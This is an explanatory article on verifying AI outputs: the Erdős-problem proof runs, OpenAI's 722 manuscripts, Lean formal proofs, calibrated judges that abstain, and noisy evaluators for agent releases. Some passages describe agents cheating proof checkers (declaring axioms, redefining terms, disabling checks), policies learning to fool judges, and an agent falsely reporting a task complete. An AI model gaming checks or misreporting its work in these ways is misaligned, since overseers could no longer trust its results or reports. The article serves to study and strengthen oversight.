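Many of the 50 misdirected answers came from ambiguous terms. Nobody had told Aletheia which conventions the database uses, so it could, for example, pick the wrong one of two accepted meanings of "convolution". Other problems were missing a condition, which made them too easy. In one case, the database had accurately copied a problem that Erdős misstated in a paper.

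Even a proof verifier that never made a mistake about correctness would have passed all 63 valid answers, though only 13 of them (21%) answered the question Erdős meant.

Finding out whether a solution was new took more work than checking it. Only 4 of the 13 were new, and 2 of those solved just part of a problem. Aletheia had found 5 of the others in the literature and rediscovered the remaining 4. The count of new solutions was once 9 and fell only because the team and outside experts kept finding earlier solutions. The quick first reading had already removed most of the 137 wrong proofs, so they were not the main burden on the specialists.

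The human grades aren't perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because it called an important step "standard" without proving it. They discussed the answer and still disagreed.

### Why the precision was so low

Aletheia does much better on easier problems:

| Problems | Share answered | Share of answers that were right |
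| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad problems (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| Doctoral-level exercises (FutureMath Basic) | under 60% | over 82% |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% of those graded |

The low base rate of correct answers probably explains more of the difference than the Erdős run's somewhat older base model, which can hardly account for such a large gap. The generator can solve so few of the open problems that most of the answers even a careful verifier approves will be wrong.

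Repeated revision makes this worse, because the verifier can make a mistake on every draft. Suppose it wrongly approves only one flawed draft in 40, its errors are independent, and the agent writes up to ten drafts. It will then approve a wrong answer to 22% of the problems that the agent can't solve. The actual rate was at least that high. If none of the 488 unanswered problems had a correct draft, the verifier approved wrong answers to 137 of the 625 problems that the agent couldn't solve, or 22%. If some did have one, fewer problems would count as unsolved, and the rate would be higher.

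The ability to return no answer is valuable. On First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published, the agent Aletheia gave no answer to four. OpenAI instead relied partly on people, who chose the best of a few attempts for some of the entries in its *First Proof submissions*. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept an agent that solves fewer problems if its answers were right more often, because experts have little time to check them.

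### The 488 problems nobody read

These results don't show how many solutions the verifier rejected. Feng and colleagues say that their team could not have evaluated the outputs on all the open problems, and their account of the human evaluation doesn't mention checking even a sample of the 488 rejected problems. The true-accept rate *t* is therefore unknown. If the verifier rejected intended solutions to *m* problems, then *t* = 13/(13 + *m*), which is 1 if *m* = 0 and 0.5 if *m* = 13. If *m* = 30, solutions were about as common among the rejected problems as among the approved ones, and the team would have done about as well by reading the outputs on 212 problems chosen at random.

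If mathematicians had read the last drafts for 100 of the 488 problems, chosen at random, and found no solution, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the verifier had missed no more than about 13 solutions. With a sample of 50, the limit would have been about 28, which hardly rules out that the verifier was useless. Reading 100 more answers is a lot to ask of a team that had just read 212, but no method requiring less work would have shown whether the verifier was finding most of the solutions.

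There is some indirect evidence that Aletheia missed solvable problems. The paper lists six Erdős problems that other people solved with language models after the December run, and none is among Aletheia's 13. But Aletheia may never have written a correct solution to any of the six, so they are better evidence of the whole system's limits than of the verifier's.

The quick human reading could also have lost solutions. It removed at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers, since only 27 answers remained. Most of those removed presumably answered the wrong question, but the team acknowledges that its judgments may have been noisier because it chose speed over accuracy at this stage.

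### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A wrong proof can do more harm if it is published than if one mathematician reads and discards it, because it may mislead many readers and be used in other people's arguments. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow, so OpenAI did not require a Lean proof before publishing. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public.

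On October 7, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By October 10, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for mathematics at this level.

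Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of results had a complete Lean proof. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reported that around 45% of papers had some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code.

The absence of Lean code from all three failed papers is almost no statistical evidence that Lean proofs are more reliable. The three papers failed because of one shared error, so they count as one failure. Even if Lean proofs were no more reliable than the others, a single failure would have had a better than even chance of falling among the papers without Lean code. The better argument for Lean is that it would not have accepted a step with the wrong sign unless the conclusion followed anyway.

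If OpenAI had published only results with a complete Lean proof, it would have held back about 420 of the 722 manuscripts, based on Leech and colleagues' figure. Those include the three bad ones, but also hundreds in which nobody had yet found a fatal error. This rule would probably have been too strict for preprints, since OpenAI could withdraw or correct them and had warned readers about the ones without Lean proofs. A strict rule is easier to justify when other work builds on a result. For example, the paper that settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

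OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and more than 3,600 of them led to no published result. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of those, a check that accepted 1% of wrong proofs would have let through 36, about one for every ten problems in the release. Publishing the number of attempts was therefore useful, although it doesn't show how many wrong proofs OpenAI's own checks stopped. Constantin reports that an independent advisory group had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues counted only ten proofs that came with their prompts.

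Human refereeing would be a very slow alternative. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions in the second round of First Proof, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, OpenAI's release would have needed more than 550 referees. Besides correctness, they would have judged novelty, exposition and citations, which Lean cannot assess.

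### What a proof checker certifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, Aletheia could not have justified the disputed step in problem 1051 by calling it "standard". The step would have needed its own proof or one from Lean's mathematical library.

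This makes Lean much harder to fool than a judge, but an AI agent can still cheat by declaring the result itself as an axiom, redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, proving a different theorem that looks similar, or switching off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these tricks with a program called Comparator, which compiles the agent's proof in an isolated environment. Comparator accepts the proof only if the statement and every definition behind it match a trusted copy, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each step, accepts the whole proof when it rechecks it from scratch.

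People still have to trust Comparator, the isolated environment and the kernel. The kernel could be faulty, since Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, according to Xena. But every proof relies on the same few programs, so checking them benefits all users.

The trusted statement is a more common source of trouble, because somebody has to write a new one for every problem. Xena gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a version of the theorem about all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this faulty version as grammatical, though no correct proof of it can exist. But if an agent could earn credit for either proving or disproving the statement, it could do so with a one-line disproof that does not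 refute Fermat's Last Theorem.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the density of a set. "Density" has several technical meanings, and an AI agent disproved the formal version of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another. The version under a third meaning remains open. The verdicts were all correct, but they could not settle which question Erdős had asked.

Some formal statements are much easier for people to check than others. Leech and colleagues point to one of OpenAI's results on the Riemann zeta function, whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition. An expert can read it in minutes without reading the 199-page paper. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups,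 a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the proof should have failed. The proof is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad, because a longer list makes it easier to prove that nothing is missing.

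By Xena's estimate, OpenAI's Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems (13%) leaves out the main theorem of the paper, often because it covers only intermediate results. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that these files covered the main theorems, but a reader who assumed that any paper with Lean code had its main theorem checked would be wrong in about 38 cases.

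People have to check the statements, and in November they had not yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release. Google DeepMind similarly warns readers of *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalised papers, that Lean has checked the code but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the original ones.

Requiring formal proofs also excludes some good work. Agents may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly if it relies on published results that Lean's library lacks. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models a budget of $300 for each of 68 problems and accepted only Lean proofs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that such scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

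The work needed to produce a formal proof is falling fast. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and Anthropic asked Xena's author to look it over. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

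Lean can't show whether a theorem matters. One of Aletheia's 13 successes was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 Chinese exam for high-school students. Lean would have accepted a correct formal proof of it just as it would for a major discovery. For the benchmark, Bloom addressed this by choosing problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal, a choice he calls "very personal and subjective".

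### Choosing research proposals without a checker

Choosing which research to pursue depends almost entirely on that kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can exercise it on proposed experiments in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference. Human researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

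With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Even if Fable 5's true rate is 60%, it would be of limited use. Suppose a laboratory picks one of 16 proposals through a knockout tournament with four rounds of paired comparisons. If the best proposal wins each comparison 60% of the time, it wins the tournament 13% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice. At the human rate of 77%, it wins 35% of the time. The real figures could well be lower for both models and people, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which researchers felt sure, and many pairs in an ordinary set of proposals are harder to judge.

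The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, though they may have learned more from a different one. Mathematicians could still read a sample of the 488 rejected drafts for the Erdős problems, but researchers would have to run some of the rejected experiments to find out what a laboratory loses when a judge rejects good proposals.

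## Judges that send uncertain cases to people

A judge that is often wrong can still save people work if its confidence shows which of its verdicts to trust. In selective evaluation, the judge gives each case a verdict and a confidence score, such as the probability it assigns to the word "True". Developers first run the judge on a sample that people have labelled, and use the results to set a confidence threshold. Verdicts above the threshold stand, and the judge abstains on the remaining cases, which people decide. In the earlier triage example, nurses read the replies that the judge flagged as bad. With selective evaluation, they would read the replies on which the judge had low confidence, whether it rated them good or bad.

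### Setting the threshold

Suppose the chatbot company wants at most 5% of the automatic verdicts to be wrong. It tries a threshold on its labelled sample, and 300 verdicts pass, of which 6 (2%) are wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. The company therefore calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce 6 or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. The bound is about 3.9%, so the threshold meets the target.

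With 12 wrong verdicts (4%), the bound would be about 6.4%. The company would have to raise the threshold even though the observed error rate is below 5%, because a judge with a true error rate of 5% makes 12 or fewer errors in 300 verdicts about a quarter of the time. At this sample size, the company can tolerate at most 8 errors. A sample of fewer than 59 accepted verdicts can't show that a judge meets a 5% target, even if none of them are wrong.

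The calculation allows a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold, but only for one threshold chosen in advance. If the company tried 20 thresholds that were all slightly too lenient, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Real thresholds share most of their verdicts, so the risk is smaller but still above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, which makes each test much harder to pass.

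Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The company lists its thresholds in advance from strictest to most lenient, tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. It can end up with a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The list has to start at a threshold that accepts enough verdicts, or the first test will fail for lack of data.

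### Factual answers and a web search

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge try again before it abstains. The judge reads a question and a model's answer, with no reference answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Its uncertainty is highest when the two words are equally probable. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question and the judge decides again with the top three results in its prompt. The new verdict has its own threshold, and the judge abstains if it is still too uncertain.

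The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Three (TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open) also appeared in Yue and Vance's experiments, and the fourth, HotpotQA, requires combining several facts. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters checked answers from two models. In each of 100 trials, the researchers set the thresholds on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that the Qwen3-14B judge decided automatically, with the error rate of those verdicts in brackets.

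| Dataset | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 15% | Target 20% | Target 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 21% (4%) | 78% (9%) | 98% (13%) | 100% (14%) | 100% (14%) |
| PopQA | 19% (2%) | 89% (9%) | 100% (12%) | 100% (12%) | 100% (12%) |
| HotpotQA | 2% (2%) | 26% (8%) | 64% (13%) | 86% (18%) | 100% (22%) |
| NQ-Open | 0% (0%) | 5% (5%) | 56% (13%) | 81% (18%) | 99% (22%) |

The average error stayed within the target for every combination of judge, model and dataset. At a 5% target, however, people would have to decide about four fifths of the cases or more. At looser targets, the judge sometimes doesn't need to abstain. On PopQA, for example, it is right 88% of the time when it has search results, so it meets a 15% target without abstaining. Answers from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B were harder to judge. On HotpotQA at a 20% target, the same judge decided 53% of them, compared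 with 86% of Qwen3-8B's.

No people reviewed the cases on which the judges abstained. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference, so an "error" here means a disagreement with this small model. The labelling method strongly affected the results on NQ-Open, where requiring an exact text match instead cut the share of cases decided at a 15% target from 56% to zero.

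It is also unclear how much the web search helped. On HotpotQA with a 20% target, the Qwen3-8B judge decided 5% of cases without the second step and 74% with it. It still decided 57% with the second prompt but no search results, so most of the gain here seems to have come from the change of prompt, though Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence.

The formal guarantee also covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, as the researchers acknowledge. In their main results, they chose the pair that decided the most cases, out of as many as a million, and did not correct for this search. Separately, they tested a Bonferroni correction. With a million pairs, the corrected upper bound on the error rate is 5.4% even when 300 accepted verdicts contain no errors. The correction cut the share of cases the Qwen3-8B judge decided from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA at a 10% error target, and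 from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open at a 20% target. It is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. Testing a short list of pairs in a fixed order would probably reduce the share much less.

### Passing cases to stronger judges

This use of calibrated thresholds for language-model judges goes back to *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). The judges chose the better of two answers, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the human preference. To save money, the researchers arranged the judges in a cascade, starting with Mistral-7B. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence was also too low, to GPT-4. The cascade abstained when GPT-4's confidence was too low as well.

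Each judge needs its own threshold, which the researchers set using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges had left undecided. These cases are harder than average, so a threshold based on all cases would be too lenient. The researchers also divided the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the three judges. Every automatic verdict comes from one of the judges, so if all three meet the target, the cascade does too.

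They tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They used 500 labelled cases and set a target of 85% agreement. The last column shows how often the method met the target across 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share decided | Splits that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
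| Cascade, thresholds set by the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows why the upper bound is necessary. A threshold whose observed error is just within the target fails nearly half the time on new cases. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair, because the researchers measured confidence by prompting each judge five times with different examples of human preferences. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still decided 60.9% of the pairs.

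The cases that the cascade leaves undecided are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the cascade had decided, compared with 82% on pairs it had not. A single reviewer may therefore not be enough to settle an undecided case.

A cascade also can't correct the first judge's confident mistakes, because it passes on only the uncertain cases. Stronger judges may not do much better on the cases they receive. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that cheap decision models and expensive judges tend to err on the same items.

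### Choosing among more than two answers

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choices among 5 to 20 answers. With so many options, the judge spreads its probability more thinly, and its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. The researchers measured this by comparing pairs of thresholds for the Qwen2.5-72B judge on a set of summaries. The stricter threshold gave lower agreement with people in 14% of comparisons when there were 5 summaries to choose from, and in 34% when there were 20.

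Their solution has two stages. The judge first narrows the answers to a shortlist, which the researchers make long enough to include people's preferred answer at least 90% of the time. The judge then picks the top answer on the shortlist if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise abstains. If the second stage is also right 90% of the time, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This figure depends on an extra assumption, roughly that the preferred answer isn't missing from the shortlist more often when the judge is confident. The researchers checked this on their data but can't prove it in general.

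With ten summaries and gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the two-stage method decided 70% of cases and met the 81% target in 96.8% of splits. A one-stage version decided 56% and met the target in 76.4%. A three-judge cascade with two stages at each step decided 81% of cases.

The size of this advantage is doubtful for two reasons. Fixed-sequence testing should protect the one-stage version even when confidence is a poor guide, because the test would stop early and the judge would abstain more often. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In one of the one-stage tests with Llama-3-8B, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet 53.8% of splits reportedly reached 81%. With that average and spread, no more than about 31% of splits could have reached 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

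### What the guarantee leaves out

All these methods limit the overall share of wrong verdicts, so when bad outputs are rare, a judge can meet the limit and still miss every one. In the first section, 2% of the chatbot's replies were bad. A judge that confidently approved every reply would be wrong 2% of the time, which meets a 5% target. The company could therefore set a separate limit on the share of bad replies that the judge approves. To show that this share is at most 5%, it would need at least 59 labelled bad replies, with none of them approved. Because only 2% of replies are bad, the company would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen replies to find that many.

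The guarantee also covers only the average across different kinds of cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 automatic verdicts concern drug interactions. If 20 of those and 10 of the others are wrong, the error rate is 3% overall but 40% for drug interactions. If the judge is just as confident in its wrong verdicts on drug interactions as in its right ones, raising the confidence threshold won't lower that 40%.

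A guarantee on the overall error rate can fail when the mix of cases changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on models that answered multiple-choice science questions or abstained. They used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set a single threshold for a 10% error target. They then made half of the test questions hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B, 32% with Llama-3.1-8B and 15% with Gemma-3-4B. Without the change, it exceeded 10% in 9 to 11% of trials.

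Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty eliminated these failures for Qwen and Llama, but not for Gemma. This protection reduced the share of questions that Qwen answered from 85% to 48% when Salem and colleagues required all groups to meet the target at once. Developers also have to know in advance which groups to separate.

Changing the model under evaluation can have the same effect, even if the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates, so that the same score corresponds to worse answers. It recommends testing the calibration on labelled outputs from each new policy and, if the test fails, either recalibrating or making no claims about absolute quality. Changing the prompt can also make an old threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old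 threshold, its error rate was 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of questions Qwen answered from 67% to 36%.

A judge can still meet its target after some changes. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on the outputs of some chatbots, tested them on the outputs of others, and still met each target in over 90% of splits. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, when many of the top results had changed. The average error stayed within the target, and the share of cases the judge decided changed by no more than six percentage points.

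Neither test involved a policy trained against the judge. Such a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Range-GRPO* (2026) warns that updates during training can invalidate a guarantee, and tries to compensate by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the policy's current outputs. Monitoring accuracy may not reveal the problem in time. *SHIFT-JEV* cites a finding that repeated fine-tuning breaks this kind of guarantee before accuracy falls.

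Some methods offer a weaker guarantee by design. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's earlier *SCOPE* (2026) guarantees only that the error rate stays within the target on average over many possible calibration samples. At a 5% target, its rule would allow 14 errors in 300 accepted verdicts, compared with 8 under the upper bound. The judge can then decide more cases, but a company calibrates with only one sample, and if that sample is unlucky, the error rate could exceed the target.

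### Accuracy and informative confidence

How much review a judge saves depends heavily on whether its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose two judges each assess 1,000 labelled cases, and the target is an error rate of at most 5% among verdicts accepted without review. The first judge is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. About 10% of its verdicts are wrong at every confidence threshold, so people have to decide all the cases. The second judge is right only 80% of the time, but 600 of its verdicts have high confidence, and just 12 of those are wrong. The upper bound on their error rate is about 3.2%, so those verdicts can be accepted, and people have to decide only the other 400 cases.

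The clearest real evidence comes from changing the confidence score while keeping the verdicts the same. Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to the Qwen3-8B judge that used the judge's internal state to predict whether each verdict was correct. This raised the share of cases the judge decided from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at a 10% target, and from zero to 71% on PopQA at a 5% target. On TriviaQA at a 5% target, however, the share fell from 12% to zero.

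A slightly more accurate judge can decide fewer cases. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B was right 79% of the time with search results and Llama-3.1-8B 78%, yet at a 15% target Qwen decided 24% of cases and Llama 61%. Llama was more accurate without search, which explains part of the gap. In *SCOPE*, where judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, Llama-3.1-70B was slightly less accurate than Qwen2.5-32B (76.7% against 78.4%) but decided slightly more cases at a 10% target (54.3% against 50.2%).

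In those tests, the numerical confidence ratings requested from the four judges separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.50. Scores based on the judges' probabilities, averaged over both orders of the two answers, had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.82.

The judge with the highest AUC doesn't always reduce human review the most. On one of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-14B had the highest AUC of the four judges (0.78, compared with 0.74 for Llama-3.1-70B) but decided fewer cases than Llama (50.4% compared with 54.3%). AUC covers the whole range of confidence, whereas the reduction in review depends on how many verdicts a judge can make while keeping its errors within the target. A developer choosing a judge should therefore compare the share of cases each one decides at the intended target, using labelled cases from the system it will evaluate.

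## Deciding which version of an agent to release

A developer choosing between two versions of an agent compares averages over many tasks, so they don't have to trust any single verdict from the evaluator. Mishler argues in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that an evaluator can therefore pick the better version even if it is too unreliable to block individual outputs. The statistics in this post need checking because it comes from TensorZero, which makes software for developing such agents.

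### Ranking versions with noisy verdicts

Mishler used five tasks, including the word game Wordle, data extraction and business management. For each task, 25 versions of an agent, with different models and prompts, completed 50 runs each. A program measured how well each run went, and an evaluator written by a language model scored the same run. The table shows how closely the two agreed.

| Task | Correlation, single runs of one version | Correlation, version averages | Pairs of versions ordered correctly |
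| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Data extraction (named entities) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Data extraction (NDA) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

On Wordle, the evaluator was poor at telling which of two runs had gone better, but it ranked 87% of pairs of versions correctly because errors on single runs largely cancelled out. The results in the last two rows are much less impressive, since guessing would get 50%.

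These percentages don't show how often the evaluator would find the version that does better on new tasks. For each version, the program's average and the evaluator's average come from the same 50 runs, so a lucky set of runs raises both. If two versions really succeed on 50% and 55% of tasks, the worse one comes out ahead in about 30% of tests with 50 runs each (counting half of the ties), yet Mishler's method would give a perfect evaluator a score of 100%. The versions also used different models, so many of the 300 pairs probably differed more than an agent and its next release would.

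Mishler also acknowledges the problem of bias from the first section: if the evaluator favours the worse version strongly enough, more runs won't help.

### How many tasks a weak evaluator needs

An unbiased evaluator can still need many tasks to tell two versions apart. By the acceptance-rate formula, if *t* and *f* are the same for both versions, the gap between their acceptance rates is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*. The random variation in the acceptance rates stays about the same size, so the number of tasks needed grows roughly as 1/(*t* − *f*)².

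If the true success rates are 50% and 55%, the better version has a 95% chance of scoring higher after about this many tasks per version (assuming independent runs and equal rates of false accepts and false rejects):

| *t* − *f* | Tasks per version |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (perfect evaluator) | 540 |
| 0.8 | 840 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |
| 0.2 | 13,500 |

The rule underestimates how many outputs are needed when almost all of them are good. The chatbot versions in the first section gave good replies 96% and 98% of the time, and a perfect evaluator would need about 390 replies from each. For an evaluator with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the rule gives about 610, but the actual number is about 2,300. A perfect evaluator's scores hardly vary when nearly every reply is good, whereas the weaker evaluator's false rejects add a lot of noise.

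Correcting the scores doesn't make the versions easier to tell apart. Dividing by *t* − *f* restores the gap to its true size but enlarges the noise by the same factor, and Fiedler cites a derivation in which the variance of the corrected score grows as 1/(*t* − *f*)². A small hand-labelled sample can therefore be more useful than a very large number of judge verdicts. In simulations for *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a test based on 10,000 judge verdicts beat a direct test on 100 labelled outputs only when *t* was high and *f* was low.

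Judges of real agents can have a very low *t* − *f*. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and are graded by each project's own tests. Three judges read each fix without running it. Their median *t* − *f* ranged from 0.19 to 0.38, so by the rule above they would need 7 to 28 times as many tasks as the tests do.

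Running both versions on the same tasks removes some of the noise from the test results as well as from the judge's scores. Li shows that, if the judge is unbiased, *N* judged tasks are about as informative as *N*ρ² tasks with true results, where ρ is the correlation between the judged and true differences between the versions on a task. The median ρ was 0.213, so 250 judged tasks are about as informative as 11 with true results.

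### When a better agent's failures look better

The assumption that *t* and *f* are the same for both versions also failed in Li's study. After adjusting for the task, Li found that the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half, apparently because stronger agents write more convincing wrong answers.

This bias often favours the right version, since it adds to the score of the better agent, but it can also make a trivial difference look like progress. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before seeing any verdicts and had three judges compare each pair, giving 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge's results showed a statistically significant improvement but the test results did not. For example, a settings change lowered the success rate of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.4 points,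 but two judges scored the new version 8.0 and 9.6 points higher. In none of the 60 comparisons did a judge show a statistically significant preference for a version that was significantly worse.

Such a reversal occurred with customer-service agents. On retail tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge GPT-6 Sol scored it 17.8 points higher. The company's policy prohibited agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent did this 7.4 times per successful retail conversation on average, and the GPT-4o agent 0.5 times. The benchmark's reward does not take this rule into account, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in nearly a third of its rejections of the Claude agent's successful conversations. If the developer cares about the rule, the judge may have been right to penalise the agent. A reversed ranking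 can therefore mean that the judge and the reference measure different things.

The results for the coding agents also support Fiedler's warning against using one pair of rates for two models. When Li corrected each new version's score with the old version's *t* and *f*, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because dividing by a small *t* − *f* magnified the differences in the judge's errors.

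Li recommends labelling the current outputs of both versions on the same randomly chosen tasks. Once those labels exist, a weak judge adds little precision. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it.

### A release test for customer-service agents

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how often a common kind of release test picks the wrong agent. It tested 25 agents, using models from six providers, on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A language model played the customer. A judge then read the whole conversation, including the agent's database operations, and scored it from 1 to 7. The judge's instructions ranked compliance with company policy first, then solving the customer's problem, efficiency and professionalism. Under this procedure, a developer releases the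 agent with the higher average score.

The researchers checked the rankings against the benchmark's own reward, which relies mostly on ordinary code to test whether the agent left the database in the correct state. Across about 3,700 conversations, the ranking by the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by reward. Replacing the simulated customer with a model from another developer hardly changed the correlation (0.93).

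The information available to the judge matters a great deal. The researchers also had a judge read only the conversation with the customer and rate how satisfying it felt.

| Evaluator | Failure rate among conversations it rated highly | Failure rate among all conversations | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release judge | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| Satisfaction judge | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Three people rating satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |

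The people rated a separate sample of 150 conversations that contained more failures. Their satisfaction ratings didn't help identify which conversations had succeeded. In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders. The agent missed one but reported that it had changed them all. The people gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7 on average, and both judges gave it 7. The release judge is given the database operations, but it doesn't always detect that one is missing.

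### Near-equal versions

The high overall correlation depends on the agents' wide range of success rates, from 28% to 87%. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore counted the pairs in which the judge ranked the agent with the lower reward higher. Opus 4.8 did this in 0.9% of the 211 pairs whose rewards were at least 10 percentage points apart, and in 27 of the 87 closer pairs (31%). The 95% interval for the closer pairs is wide, from 11.6% to 50%, because they involve only 13 underlying models.

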